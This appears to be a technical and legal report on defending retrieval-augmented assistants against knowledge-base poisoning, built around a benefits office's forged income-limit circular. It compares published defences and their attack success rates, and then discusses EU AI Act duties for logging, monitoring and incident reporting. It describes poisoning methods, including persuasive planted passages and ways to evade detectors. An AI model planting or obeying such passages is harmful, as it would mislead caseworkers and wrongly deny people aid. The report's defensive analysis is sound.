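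2. It drops passages whose opening words largely repeat the question.
3. A language model answers the question from memory, and the software drops passages that strongly contradict that answer. By default, this check runs only when the first two disagree.

They tested the system with GPT-3.5-turbo on 100 questions from each of three sets, with five planted passages per question.

| Question set | Attack success without defence | Attack success with TRIS | Correct answers, no attack or defence | Correct answers under attack with TRIS |
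|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 67% | 3% | 76% | 74% |
| HotpotQA | 87% | 14% | 74% | 58% |
| MS-MARCO | 64% | 4% | 82% | 76% |

Most of this success comes from the second check, which on its own cut attack success on Natural Questions from 67% to 4% and took 8 milliseconds. It detects a pattern typical of one well-known attack. When the attacker knew the design but not its settings, the first two checks let 32% of attacks through. Running the third check every time reduced that to 15% but added 16 to 19 seconds per question, which may be too long for a caseworker with an applicant at the desk.

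The third check also depends on what the model learned in training. On ten questions about later events, it made no judgement. That failure is safe, but it means the check would not help with a circular issued last month. The check could do harm in January, when a model that learned last year's limit may treat the genuine new circular as a contradiction. TRIS is supposed to spare passages that show evidence of a real update, but the persuasive passages that Korn tested imitate one by calling the correct answer outdated and citing newer data.

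An operator would also have to retrieve more passages than the benefits assistant does now. With only five passages, the grouping became unreliable and attacks succeeded 85% to 93% of the time. With ten or more, the success rate settled at 3% to 4%.

### Letting the passages vote

New attacks have repeatedly broken defences that looked strong in earlier tests. In *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) therefore designed RobustRAG, a defence whose protection they could prove for some questions. The model answers from each passage separately, and software combines the answers. A planted passage, or an instruction hidden in one, can then corrupt only the answer drawn from that passage.

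The proof is easiest to follow for a simple vote. Suppose an attacker has planted m of the k passages the retriever returns. These displace the m lowest-ranked genuine passages, leaving k − m. If the leading answer among the remaining genuine passages is more than m votes ahead of the runner-up, the attacker cannot change the result, whatever the planted passages contain.

For the two-person income limit, which is really €2,100, five passages could vote as follows:

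| Planted passages | Votes from the genuine passages | Lead | What the guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Four for €2,100 | 4 | €2,100 wins |
| 1 | Three for €2,100, one for €1,900 | 2 | €2,100 wins |
| 1 | Two for €2,100, one for €1,900, one without an answer | 1 | Nothing, because the planted vote can force a tie |
| 2 | Three for €2,100 | 3 | €2,100 wins |
| 3 | Two for €2,100 | 2 | Nothing |
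| 1 | One for €2,100, three for €1,900 | 2 | €1,900 wins |

The last row describes the benefits office's case if the prompt contains the genuine circular and three notes on single applicants, and the model misreads the notes. The vote then guarantees the wrong figure, because the proof applies to the leading answer whether or not it is true. If the model recognises that the notes are irrelevant, the circular and the forgery have one vote each. Voting helps the office only if several official documents state the limit and the retriever finds them.

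The office can run this calculation on its reference questions, using an index it trusts, to learn which answers would survive one or two planted passages. This is not possible for a live question, because the office does not know how many of the five passages are planted.

Free-text answers are harder to count than votes, since "€2,100" and "the limit is 2,100 euros a month" mean the same thing. One version of RobustRAG extracts keywords from each separate answer, keeps those that enough answers share, and has the model write a final answer from those keywords alone. Xiang and colleagues mostly tested it with ten retrieved passages, one of them planted. On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about the news, it answered 71% correctly without an attack, compared with 69% for plain RAG. For 38% of the questions, they could prove that the answer would stay correct whatever the planted passage said.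 The success rate of actual attacks fell from over 90% to about 10%.

RobustRAG needs a model call for each passage or group of passages. It also works poorly when no single passage supports the full answer, for example when one circular contains a rule and another contains its exceptions.

*RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) also relies on a majority, but applies it before the model answers. A separate, smaller model reads the question once alone and once with each passage, and the software records how each passage shifts that model's internal state. The software then finds the centre of these shifts with a method that a minority of extreme values cannot move far, drops the passages furthest from the centre and passes at most half of the original set to the answering model. The proof that this removes every planted passage mainly assumes that fewer than half the retrieved passages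 are planted and that their shifts are clearly separate from those of the genuine passages.

The second condition often fails in practice. With one planted passage in ten, the attack succeeded about 6% of the time, averaged over three question sets. The success rate rose to 22% with three in ten, still a clear minority, and to 36% with four. An operator also cannot check the condition without already knowing which passages are planted.

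Quan and colleagues also tested several defences under the same conditions, with one planted passage in ten. These results are for Mistral-7B, a small model, and the times are for the Natural Questions dataset.

| Defence | Natural Questions: correct without attack | Natural Questions: attack success | HotpotQA: correct without attack | HotpotQA: attack success | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
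| None | 71% | 40% | 73% | 60% | 0.49 |
| RobustRAG | 64% | 11% | 57% | 30% | 3.15 |
| TrustRAG | 76% | 18% | 68% | 17% | 2.80 |
| RAGSentinel | 69% | 4% | 68% | 9% | 0.99 |

RAGSentinel looks like the best defence here, but its accuracy depends on the model. With Llama-3.1-8B, it lost 7 to 15 percentage points of accuracy on clean questions. Attackers who knew the method raised their success rate only slightly, to at most 11%, but Quan and colleagues assumed these attackers could not query the smaller model that does the filtering.

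Results for rival defences need particular caution, because each team tunes its own system more carefully. In the first comparison in *TRIS*, RobustRAG held attack success on HotpotQA to 1% but answered only 5% of questions correctly. After Bin Munir and colleagues adjusted one threshold, it answered 67% correctly with 3% attack success, in a smaller test of 30 questions. They then withdrew any claim that their own system was better at stopping attacks than a well-tuned RobustRAG. A low attack success rate means little by itself, since a system that refuses every question cannot be misled. *PRA-RAG* (2026) therefore defines the goal as the lowest attack success rate that keeps accuracy above a minimum set by the user.

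Every defence of this kind favours the majority of passages, which can be out of date. Quan and colleagues argue that a false claim leaves a trace in the smaller model's internal state that an attacker cannot erase, but their worked examples suggest that the filter measures how much a passage differs from the others. In one example, two harmless lists of frequently asked questions scored further from the centre than one of the planted passages. In the first week of January, the passage that differs most from the older notes may well be the genuine new circular. The office should therefore filter passages by validity date before applying any of these defences.

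### Detectors inside the model

Some detectors examine the language model while it answers. RevPRAG looks for unusual patterns in the model's activations, the values it computes internally. *When Context Bites* (Ren, Luo and colleagues, 2026) presents D-SCAN, which uses attention, the weights that determine how much each part of the prompt influences the next word. In the paper's tests, poisoned prompts made the model more confident, so an alarm for uncertain answers would have missed them. But the model's attention concentrated on the planted passages, while it spread more evenly in clean prompts.

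Ren and colleagues trained a simple classifier on such measurements and tested it on three sets of questions that require combining several facts. In half the prompts, they replaced two of the five passages with planted ones, and they left the other half clean. They report AUC, the probability that a poisoned prompt scores higher than a clean one, where 0.5 is chance. Their method, D-SCAN, reached 0.83 to 0.93 with ten runs per question and 0.80 to 0.88 with one run, as in normal use. RevPRAG reached 0.71 to 0.75.

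The benefits office would have trouble using either detector. Both need access to the model's internal values, which companies that host language models rarely give their customers. D-SCAN's tests also used planted passages from only one attack method. The signal suits questions that need several passages, but a question about an income limit can be answered entirely from one circular, so a model that concentrates on that circular is working properly.

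### Two thousand false alarms

Suppose the office scans its entire index of 200,000 passages, 10 of them planted, with a detector that catches 95% of planted passages and wrongly flags 1% of genuine ones. This detector is somewhat better than RAGSentinel's filter, which missed 5% to 10% of planted passages and flagged 1% to 6% of genuine ones.

planted passages flagged = 10 × 0.95 = 9.5

genuine passages flagged = 199,990 × 0.01 ≈ 2,000

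share of flagged passages that are planted = 9.5 / 2,009.5 ≈ 0.5%

On a test set where half the passages are planted, like the one for D-SCAN, 99% of the same detector's flags would be correct. The share is lower here because genuine passages outnumber planted ones by about 20,000 to one.

If the software deleted every flagged passage automatically, it would remove about 210 genuine passages for each planted one. A detector that looks for unusual passages will tend to flag new rules and rare exceptions, which caseworkers are least likely to know by heart. An attacker who learned how the detector works could also try to get genuine documents deleted.

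For half of the flags to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.005%, or one genuine passage in 21,000. If a second check had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first one's, about 9 planted and 20 genuine passages would fail both, which would raise the share of correct flags to 31%. Two filters that both look for unusual text will make many of the same mistakes, so a check of the document's origin would be a better second check because it uses different information.

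The office can also scan only new passages. If staff add 500 a day, a 1% false alarm rate produces about five false alarms, which one person can review. The software can keep flagged passages out of the index until that person has checked them. Documents from the official register should be exempt from this hold, because a false alarm could delay a new circular.

### From a wrong answer to its source

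A reported error makes a planted passage much easier to find, because it must be among the few that the retriever returned. RAGForensics, built by Zhang, Liu and colleagues, starts from a question and the wrong answer that a user reported. It retrieves the top five passages and has a language model judge whether each one pushes towards that answer, regardless of whether the passage is true. The software removes those that do and retrieves again until it has five passages that don't.

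RAGForensics was tested on 50 wrong answers for each combination of three attacks and three question sets, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. It missed at most 3.2% of planted passages and wrongly flagged at most 2.7% of genuine ones. Even when attackers knew how it worked, it missed less than 5% of planted passages. If one in ten candidate passages is planted, about 80% of the passages it flags at those maximum error rates will be planted ones, compared with 0.5% in the scan of the whole index. The quality of the judge matters, though. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran RAGForensics with smaller models in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, and it caught between 85% and 99% of attacks.

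Checking only the documents that the assistant cites is less reliable. When asked which passages it had used for a wrong answer, the model left out 17% to 33% of the passages planted by the *PoisonedRAG* attack.

RAGForensics finds the passages behind an answer, but it cannot identify who put them there or why. If a caseworker reports the €1,900 limit, the judge would flag a forged circular, last year's genuine circular and perhaps the notes on single applicants. Only the forged circular is an attack. Zhang and colleagues also remove the flagged passages and ask the question again. If the wrong answer remains, they conclude that no attack caused it and that the model probably learned the error in training. A changed answer does not prove an attack, because removing a stale circular also changes the answer. Someone therefore has to compare each flagged passage with the ministry's register.

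The method also requires knowing the wrong answer, so it doesn't work for attacks that produce random errors. *Who Taught the Lie?* (2025) proposes another way to trace an answer, which gives each passage a responsibility score based on how it affected retrieval and the response.

Token influence attribution, the method from Chen, Chen and colleagues, needs no report. It calculates which words in each passage most affect the model's output and raises an alarm when the same influential words, often the attacker's answer, recur across most of the passages. With balanced settings, it caught about 88% of attacks and raised a false alarm on 13% of clean questions. At 5,000 questions a day, that is about 660 false alarms.

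The method took about one second per question with Llama-3.1-8B, against nine for RAGForensics, but the operator needs access to the model's internals. With those settings, a phrase also has to recur in four of the five passages, so a single forged circular would probably go undetected.

The false alarm rate rose to 39% on a small set of questions for which at least three genuine passages supported the right answer. This method treats agreement between passages as a reason for suspicion, whereas RobustRAG treats it as a reason to trust them. Both can be right, because passages may agree whether they come from independent official sources or from one person who uploaded them all. Telling these cases apart requires knowing the passages' provenance.

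None of this works well without a log. By the time somebody reports an answer, the index may have changed several times, and asking the question again may retrieve different passages. For every answer, the software should therefore record the following:

- the question, the time and the answer
- the version of the index, the language model and the prompt template
- the identifier, hash and rank of every retrieved passage, including those the answer did not cite
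- the source file of each passage, and who added it and when

The software must also keep old versions of the passages, since a hash can confirm that a text has not changed but cannot restore it.

### Quarantine and restoration

The first step after finding a planted passage is to quarantine it, which means excluding it from retrieval but keeping it in a store that only investigators can open. If Q is the set of quarantined passages, the retriever searches C without Q. An office can reverse a quarantine within minutes if the passage turns out to be genuine. Quarantine also preserves evidence, which matters because the AI Act restricts some changes to a system before the authorities know of a serious incident.

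The quarantine has to cover the source file too, or the next update will index the passage again. At first, it should also cover everything that arrived by the same route, such as all files from the same account or upload, because someone who forged one circular may have forged others that nobody has asked about yet. The office has to close that route, for example by changing the account's password, before it puts anything back.

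If investigators can't tell how much the attacker planted, restoring a snapshot is safer than removing passages one by one. Suppose the log shows that the first forged passage entered the index on 2 March, and a caseworker reported the wrong limit on 23 March. The office restores the copy from 1 March, checks each change from the following three weeks against its source, and adds back the genuine ones. The assistant will be out of date until this is finished, so the office should check and add the new circulars first.

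A snapshot is useful only if it is older than the attack. In this example, an office that keeps snapshots for two weeks would have nothing clean to restore, and an error found through an applicant's appeal may be months old. Keeping one snapshot a month for a year or more would cover most such cases. Case notes need snapshots because the office holds the only copy, but laws and circulars don't if the software can download them again from the official publishers.

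Copies that the system derived from the forged passage need the same treatment as after any deletion. Caseworkers may also have filed notes that the assistant drafted with the wrong limit. No check of their origin would catch these notes, because they have an honest author and a plausible date. The office can use the log to find which drafts used the forged passage. It should correct the filed notes visibly instead of deleting them, since they record how it reached a decision.

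Next, the office should ask the reported question again in several wordings and confirm that the genuine circular is back among the five passages. It should also run all its reference questions and compare recall with the last good result, because an overly broad quarantine may have removed genuine documents. If an error remains that no passage caused, Zhang and colleagues suggest using the attacker's technique to add a short correct passage, worded so that the retriever will find it. This improved accuracy in their tests, but each added passage is another document to update in January.

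Repairing the index does not correct the decisions caseworkers have already made. The office can search the log for every answer whose prompt contained the forged passage, whether or not the answer cited it. At 40 questions a day over 15 working days, that would be about 600 answers. Some will be correct, because the model sometimes followed the genuine circular, and some will concern the same applicant. Staff have to match the rest to case files and recalculate each claim with the €2,100 limit. Households with a monthly income between €1,900 and €2,100 come first, since the office may have wrongly refused them aid.

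## Which systems does the EU AI Act cover, who is responsible for the index, and from when?

The AI Act has no category for retrieval-augmented systems, so whether EU law obliges anyone to protect or repair an index depends on what the assistant is for. The Act's strictest duties apply to high-risk AI systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, such as part of a lift, or because its use appears in Annex III, which lists uses in eight areas, including employment, policing and public benefits.

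Whether a system is high-risk depends on its intended purpose, meaning the use for which the provider intends it. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would base this on the instructions, sales material and technical documentation together. Excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service would not be enough if the company's brochure promotes them. If a company markets an assistant for all kinds of office work and sets no consistent limits, the intended purpose would include high-risk uses.

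The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026 and took comments until 23 July. In *Intentionality Unlocked*, the European Partnership for Democracy expected a final version by the end of the year, but none seems to have appeared by early December.

### The benefits assistant and the customer-service bot

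Point 5(a) of Annex III covers systems that public authorities, or others acting for them, use to assess people's eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The European Commission lists housing benefits as essential benefits and treats the amount of a benefit as part of eligibility. The benefits assistant fits this description even though a caseworker takes the final decision, because human involvement does not change what the system is for.

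The company could still try to use the exemption in Article 6(3). Under it, a listed system is not high-risk if it only performs a narrow procedural task, improves finished human work, detects departures from past decisions, or prepares for an assessment. The draft guidelines include examples similar to the questions caseworkers ask.

| Caseworker's question | Closest example in the draft | Likely result |
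|---|---|---|
| Which circular sets the income limit? | A tool that points to the relevant legal provisions and internal guidelines | Exempt |
| How old is this applicant? | A chatbot that supplies existing facts, which the case handler must review | Exempt |
| Is this applicant below the limit? | A chatbot whose legal answers concern one particular application | High-risk |

The assistant answers all three kinds of question, so it is high-risk as a whole. The Commission assesses linked components as one system if their combined output materially influences a decision. The company could sell the first function as a separate search tool and claim the exemption for that tool.

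A question such as "What is the income limit for a two-person household?" is harder to classify. The answer is general information, which the draft treats as preparatory. But a caseworker who reads that the limit is €1,900 when it is actually €2,100 will refuse a household with an income of €2,000, even if the question wasn't about that household. A forged circular can therefore do the same damage in an exempt tool as in a high-risk one. A lawyer could argue that the exemption only covers systems that do not materially influence decisions, and that a single figure can materially influence a decision. The draft's examples don't resolve this.

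Ranking causes a similar difficulty. Under the draft, systems that score or rank the material for a decision do not qualify for the exemption for narrow procedural tasks, and a retriever does something very similar when it picks five passages out of 200,000. However, the draft also lists indexing and searching as preparatory tasks, so a search tool would have a stronger case under the exemption for those tasks.

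A system cannot be exempt if it profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate things such as their economic situation, health or reliability. An assistant would be profiling if it predicted from a case file whether an applicant was likely to commit fraud, but not if it only looked up the applicant's age.

The provider decides whether its system qualifies for an exemption. It must document its reasoning before it markets the system and register the system in an EU database. An authority can overrule the assessment and fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules.

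A shop's customer-service bot is not high-risk, because answering questions about refunds is not on the list. It may still use the same retriever and language model as the benefits assistant, and its index may be just as easy to poison, for example with a forged refund policy that could cost customers money. The bot's main duty under the Act is in Article 50, which requires that customers can tell they are dealing with an AI system. The city could run a similar bot to tell residents which office handles an application. If that bot also evaluated whether a resident qualifies for housing aid, it would probably fall under point 5(a).

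For products, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, narrowed the definition of a safety component. A system that only assists users no longer counts as one unless its failure would endanger health or safety. An assistant built into a lift to answer technicians' questions from the manual may therefore still count if a wrong answer could injure somebody.

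### Who answers for the index

The software company is the provider and the benefits office is the deployer, but the office supplies many of the documents. A retrieved passage fits most naturally under the definition of input data in Article 3(33), and the Act sets a lower standard for input data than for training data.

The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the amended text in full. Article 10 requires the data sets for training, validating and testing a system to be as complete and free of errors as possible. This rule covers the reference questions that the company uses to test the assistant before release, but not the documents in the index that answer them, such as a circular.

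Article 26(4) requires the office to ensure that the input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative for the intended purpose. This wording suits statistics about people better than legal documents. An expired circular is arguably not relevant to a claim filed today, so the duty may cover outdated passages. The duty is harder to apply to a forged circular on the right subject, because Article 26(4) does not mention accuracy or security. Article 15 mentions both, but its requirements concern the system, for which the company is responsible.

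The duty in Article 26(4) depends on who controls the data. If the company downloads the laws and circulars while the office files the case notes, the office is responsible only for the notes. The company has to deal with the rest through its design. Article 9 requires a provider to identify reasonably foreseeable risks and reduce them through design or technical information, as far as reasonably possible. After two years of published attacks, a company could hardly argue that a poisoned index was unforeseeable.

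The instructions for use connect the two sets of duties, because Article 26(1) requires the office to follow them when using the assistant. If the company writes in them that only documents from the ministry's official register may go into the circulars folder and that a second person must approve each change, the office is legally required to follow both rules. Article 26(4) alone would not clearly require this.

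Contracts have to cover much of the rest. Article 25(4) requires the company to have a written agreement with anyone who supplies a model, tool, service or component for a high-risk system. This would include the companies that host the language model and the vector database. The article exempts suppliers of free and open-source components other than general-purpose models. It does not clearly cover a customer that uploads its own documents, and it would be odd to apply it to a ministry that publishes circulars. The company and the office should therefore agree on who loads each source, how soon after publication it must be loaded, and who may quarantine a suspicious passage.

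### When the office becomes the provider

The office takes on the company's duties in any of the three situations in Article 25(1):

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system, although a contract may allocate the duties differently.
- It makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system.
- It changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk.

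The last of these is a particular danger with RAG, because a customer can change a system's purpose without writing any code. Suppose the office licenses a general document assistant, uploads its circulars and case notes, and tells caseworkers to use it to check eligibility. The office has given the product a high-risk purpose, so it is now the provider.

The original vendor then stops being the provider of that system. Under the amended Article 25(2), it must give the office technical documentation, information about known failures and access for testing, unless it clearly specified that customers must not turn the product into a high-risk system. An office that overlooks such a notice takes on all of a provider's duties and has no right to the vendor's help. If the vendor instead advertised the product for every kind of office work, the draft guidelines suggest that the product was high-risk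 from the start and that the vendor was already its provider. It is therefore worth checking the sales material as well as the contract.

Adding retrieval does not by itself make a company the provider of a general-purpose AI model, a role with separate duties under the Act. A model provider develops such a model, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. Retrieval adds text to the prompt and leaves the model's parameters unchanged, so a company that connects an existing model to an index provides a system rather than a model. Further training does change the parameters, so a company planning it should consult the Commission's 2025 guidelines on the duties of model providers, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* lists as already available.

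Who supervises the provider can also depend on who made the model. If the same corporate group makes both the model and the assistant, the Commission's AI Office supervises the provider instead of a national authority, with some exceptions. National authorities supervise the benefits office in either case.

### Which changes require a new assessment

Before marketing a high-risk system, the provider must show in a conformity assessment that the system meets the Act's requirements. The company assesses the benefits assistant itself, without an outside body. Article 43(4), which the 2026 amendment did not change, requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. Article 3(23) defines this as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the intended purpose.

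**New documents.** The index receives new circulars and case notes each week. If retrieved passages are input data, an update does not change the system, any more than a new question from a caseworker does. But an authority might regard the index as part of the system. The company can prepare for that by describing in its assessment which sources feed the index, how often they change and which checks each update must pass. Routine updates would then be planned changes and would not require a new assessment.

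**A new embedding model or language model.** Replacing either model clearly changes the system. If the company did not plan for the change and the assistant becomes less accurate, it is probably a substantial modification. A company can plan for a replacement by setting limits in advance, for example that recall on the reference questions may fall by no more than one percentage point and that tests with planted passages must not succeed more often than before. Changes that the hosting company makes without notice are much harder to plan for. A contract can require notice, and rerunning stored prompts can reveal unannounced changes.

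The city adds records of rent arrears and asks the assistant to rank applicants for social housing by urgency. The company assessed the assistant for answering legal questions about housing aid. Ranking people is a different purpose, so the change is a substantial modification even if every test result stays the same. If the office makes the change without the company, the office becomes the provider.

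Article 43(4) adds that, in systems that continue to learn after release, changes the provider determined in advance are not substantial modifications. This provision fits RAG poorly because the model's parameters stay fixed while the index changes. But the company doesn't need it, since the definition of substantial modification in Article 3(23) already excludes planned changes.

Treating the index as part of the system could make planting a forged circular a substantial modification, because the forgery is an unplanned change that makes the assistant less accurate. Article 25(1) would then make the attacker the provider. Authorities are unlikely to accept that result, which is another reason to treat passages as input data and a forgery as a fault that the company and the office must correct.

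In May 2026, the Commission was still preparing separate guidelines on Article 25 to explain when a customer becomes a provider. Limits such as the one percentage point above are therefore the company's own judgement, and an authority may later reject them.

### The dates after the 2026 amendment

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The amendment entered into force six days earlier and postponed them, because the technical standards and many national authorities were not ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first harmonised standard for these rules, on quality management, in October 2026.

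| Date | What applies or falls due |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions and the first prohibited practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other provisions, including Article 50 in general and, on paper, Articles 72 and 73 |
| 2 September 2027 | Deadline for the Commission's guidance on monitoring plans |
| 2 December 2027 | Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3, for systems on the Annex III list, such as the benefits assistant |
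| 2 August 2028 | The same sections for AI in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

Articles 72 and 73, on monitoring and on reporting serious incidents, have applied since 2 August 2026, because they are in Chapter IX and the amendment postponed only parts of Chapter III. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes that obligations the amendment does not address keep their original dates. But both articles concern high-risk systems, and Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk, does not apply to the benefits assistant until 2 December 2027.

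On one reading, the company already has to monitor the assistant and report serious incidents, because legislators named the sections they wanted to postpone and did not include Chapter IX, which contains these duties. The company can also see that its product is on the Annex III list, and a wrongful refusal of housing aid harms a family as much in 2026 as in 2028.

On the other reading, no system is legally high-risk until Article 6 applies, so the two articles do not yet bind anyone. This reading seems stronger. One purpose of monitoring under Article 72 is to check that a system continues to meet the Act's requirements, and those requirements do not apply yet. The office's duty to tell the company about incidents is also postponed, so if the two articles already applied, the company would have to report incidents that nobody was obliged to tell it about. The monitoring guidance is due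 three months before December 2027, which suggests that legislators expected monitoring to start that December. For AI in machinery, the amendment's recitals expressly align the equivalents of Articles 72 and 73 with the later start of the high-risk rules.

However, the recitals do not address the gap for Annex III systems, and a court could take the other view. The company can avoid most of the risk by starting to monitor now. Reporting may be difficult because, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, several member states had not yet appointed all their supervisory authorities in summer 2026.

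### Systems already in use

Article 111(2) exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before a cut-off date, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. The Commission's draft still gives the original cut-off of 2 August 2026. The amendment's recitals link the cut-off to the start of the high-risk rules, which suggests 2 December 2027 for the benefits assistant.

The exemption covers a type and model of system, including copies sold later. If the company lawfully supplies the assistant to one city in November 2027, it can sell the same version to other cities in 2028 under the old rules. Because public authorities use the assistant, both the company and its customers must still comply by 2 August 2030. A private company's recruitment assistant has no such deadline.

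RAG systems can keep this exemption unusually easily, because an office could replace every document in the index before 2030 without changing the assistant's design. However, adding a new reranker or a filter that checks where documents came from might count as a significant design change and end the exemption early. The company would then have a reason to delay improvements that make poisoning harder. The office can counter this by requiring security updates in its contract, even if they end the exemption.

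## What monitoring and incident reporting does the AI Act require?

Once the high-risk rules apply to the benefits assistant, Article 72, in the amended text that Osborne Clarke reproduces, requires the software company to actively and systematically collect, document and analyse data on the assistant's performance throughout its lifetime, which here means for as long as any city uses it. The data must allow the company to evaluate whether the assistant still complies with the requirements for high-risk systems.

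Article 3(18) defines performance as the ability to achieve the intended purpose, which here is helping caseworkers judge eligibility. A groundedness score doesn't measure that, because an answer can be fully grounded in an outdated circular. A better measure is the assistant's accuracy, which Article 15 requires the company to declare in the instructions for use, along with the metric it used. If the instructions state that the assistant answers 95% of the reference questions correctly, and the figure falls to 89% after a year of new documents, the company has evidence that the assistant may no longer comply.

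The office holds much of the relevant data, such as successful appeals and caseworkers' corrections. Article 72 mentions data that customers "may" provide, so the company should secure access to this data in its contract. The company can also see patterns that no single office can. If caseworkers in one city report an outdated national limit, other cities in the same country probably have the same gap in their indexes.

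Where relevant, the company must also analyse how the assistant interacts with other AI systems. For example, the office might use a separate AI tool to turn phone calls into case notes. If that tool transcribes an income figure wrongly, the figure enters the index in an ordinary note, and the assistant may later cite it. Testing either product alone would miss this error.

Article 72 requires monitoring to be proportionate to the technology and its risks, but it doesn't prescribe a metric, sample size or frequency. A yearly test would be hard to defend as proportionate for an index that changes every week.

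The company has to describe all this in a post-market monitoring plan, which is part of the technical documentation and so must exist before the first sale. The original Act told the Commission to adopt a binding template and a list of required elements by 2 February 2026. The 2026 amendment replaced this with a requirement to issue guidance, including a template, by 2 September 2027. A company may depart from guidance if it has good reasons, which helps with RAG because a template for all high-risk systems may well not cover the document index. But a company that fills in the whole template will be less sure that its plan is complete than if it had followed a binding list.

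### Would the logs show which passages produced an answer?

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically. The logs must cover events relevant to spotting risks and substantial modifications, to post-market monitoring, and to the customer's own monitoring. The article does not list what to record for a system like the benefits assistant.

The AI Act specifies what logs must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as searching for a face in a database. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. For the benefits assistant, the equivalent would be the time, the index, the question and the caseworker. That list omits the retrieved passages, and running the question again may not recover them once the index has changed.

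Article 12 is better read as requiring more than a log of questions, answers and times, though a company could argue that such a log is enough. The article requires traceability appropriate to the system's purpose, and nobody can trace a wrong income limit to its source without knowing which five passages the model received. The requirement to record events that may lead to a substantial modification also supports logging the versions of both models. No final guidance settles the matter, so an authority might accept less.

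Logging the passages takes little storage. The assistant retrieves 25,000 passages a day, and at 100 bytes per passage for an identifier and hash, six months of records take up less than half a gigabyte. Keeping the old text of those passages takes more space, and the Act does not expressly require it.

Under Articles 19 and 26(6), the company and the office must each keep the logs they control for at least six months. The period must also suit the system's purpose, which can make it longer, but data protection law can shorten it. Six months is short for benefit decisions. If an office refuses a claim in January and the applicant wins an appeal in September, a log kept for only the minimum period will already have been deleted. The office could keep case numbers, passage identifiers and hashes until the time for appeals has passed, and delete the caseworkers' full questions earlier.

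Control of the logs may also be split. If the company runs the retriever and the office holds the case files, neither alone can connect a forged passage to a refused family. Where relevant, Article 13 requires the company to describe in the instructions how the office can collect, store and interpret the logs. Article 21 lets an authority demand the logs the company controls.

### Duties that apply before anyone is harmed

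If the company has reason to think that the assistant breaches the Act, Article 20 requires it to immediately correct the fault, or withdraw, disable or recall the assistant, and to inform its customers where applicable. One outdated circular probably doesn't put the assistant in breach if retrieved passages are input data, but an update process that regularly leaves rules outdated for weeks could breach the accuracy requirement.

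A stricter duty applies if the assistant presents a risk under Article 79(1), meaning that it could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights to an unacceptable degree. Even if nobody has been harmed yet, the company must investigate at once with the office that reported the problem, and inform the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act.

Article 26(5) also requires the office to monitor the assistant as the instructions describe and pass relevant findings to the company. If the office has reason to believe that using the assistant as instructed may create such a risk, it must inform the company and the authority without undue delay and stop using the assistant. How well the office monitors depends heavily on the company's instructions. An instruction to "check answers regularly" would be far less useful than one to compare every income limit with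 the ministry's register each January.

### What counts as a serious incident

Article 73 requires a report when an incident or malfunction directly or indirectly leads to any of these harms:

- the death of a person or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- an infringement of obligations under EU law intended to protect fundamental rights
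- serious harm to property or the environment

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, published on 26 September 2025 and open for comment until 7 November, explains how the Commission would apply this definition. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* (2025) expected the final version to apply from 2 August 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum noted in summer 2026 that the final version had not appeared, and there still seems to be none as of early December. Several lists in the draft are unfinished, and the final version may differ.

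Under the draft, a system malfunctions if it falls short of the performance stated in its technical documentation. The draft's examples of an incident or malfunction include misclassifications and significant drops in accuracy. A wrong income limit would probably qualify, so most disputes will be about the harm and its cause.

A fault counts as a cause of harm if the harm would probably not have happened without it, even if a person made a decision in between. In one of the draft's examples, a bank refuses a loan because an AI system wrongly rated the applicant as unreliable. This closely resembles a caseworker relying on a wrong limit. The draft excludes harm from unexpected errors or unexpected misuse by users.

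For fundamental rights, the draft would require reports only of infringements that "significantly interfere with Charter-protected rights on a large scale" (the Charter is the EU's list of fundamental rights). The Act itself sets no such threshold, and it uses the word "serious" only for the other three kinds of harm. The Commission argues that the infringement must also be serious because Article 73 covers only serious incidents. This is somewhat circular, because the Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to any of the four harms. The Commission also makes a stronger, practical argument that without a filter, authorities would receive many reports that need no action. A court could still hold that the draft is too narrow.

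### Deadlines and first reports

The company must report as soon as it establishes that the assistant caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it. The table shows the deadlines, which run from when the company, or in some cases the office, becomes aware of the incident.

| Serious incident | Latest report | How it could arise with the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Unlikely in a city benefits office |
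| Widespread infringement | 2 days | A faulty software update affects applicants in several member states |
| Death | 10 days | A leaked address leads a violent partner to an applicant |
| Any other | 15 days | Wrong refusals or leaked case notes, if they meet the definition |

A widespread infringement broadly means unlawful conduct that harms people's collective interests in several member states. Under the draft's interpretation, the two-day limit applies only if the event is also a serious incident. An outdated national circular would not normally meet the test, but a software fault affecting customers in three countries at once could.

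Article 73(5) allows an incomplete first report, followed by a complete one, so the company can report on time without knowing how many households a fault affected. It reports to the authority of the member state where the incident occurred. If the company belongs to the same group as the maker of the language model, it generally reports to the Commission's AI Office instead.

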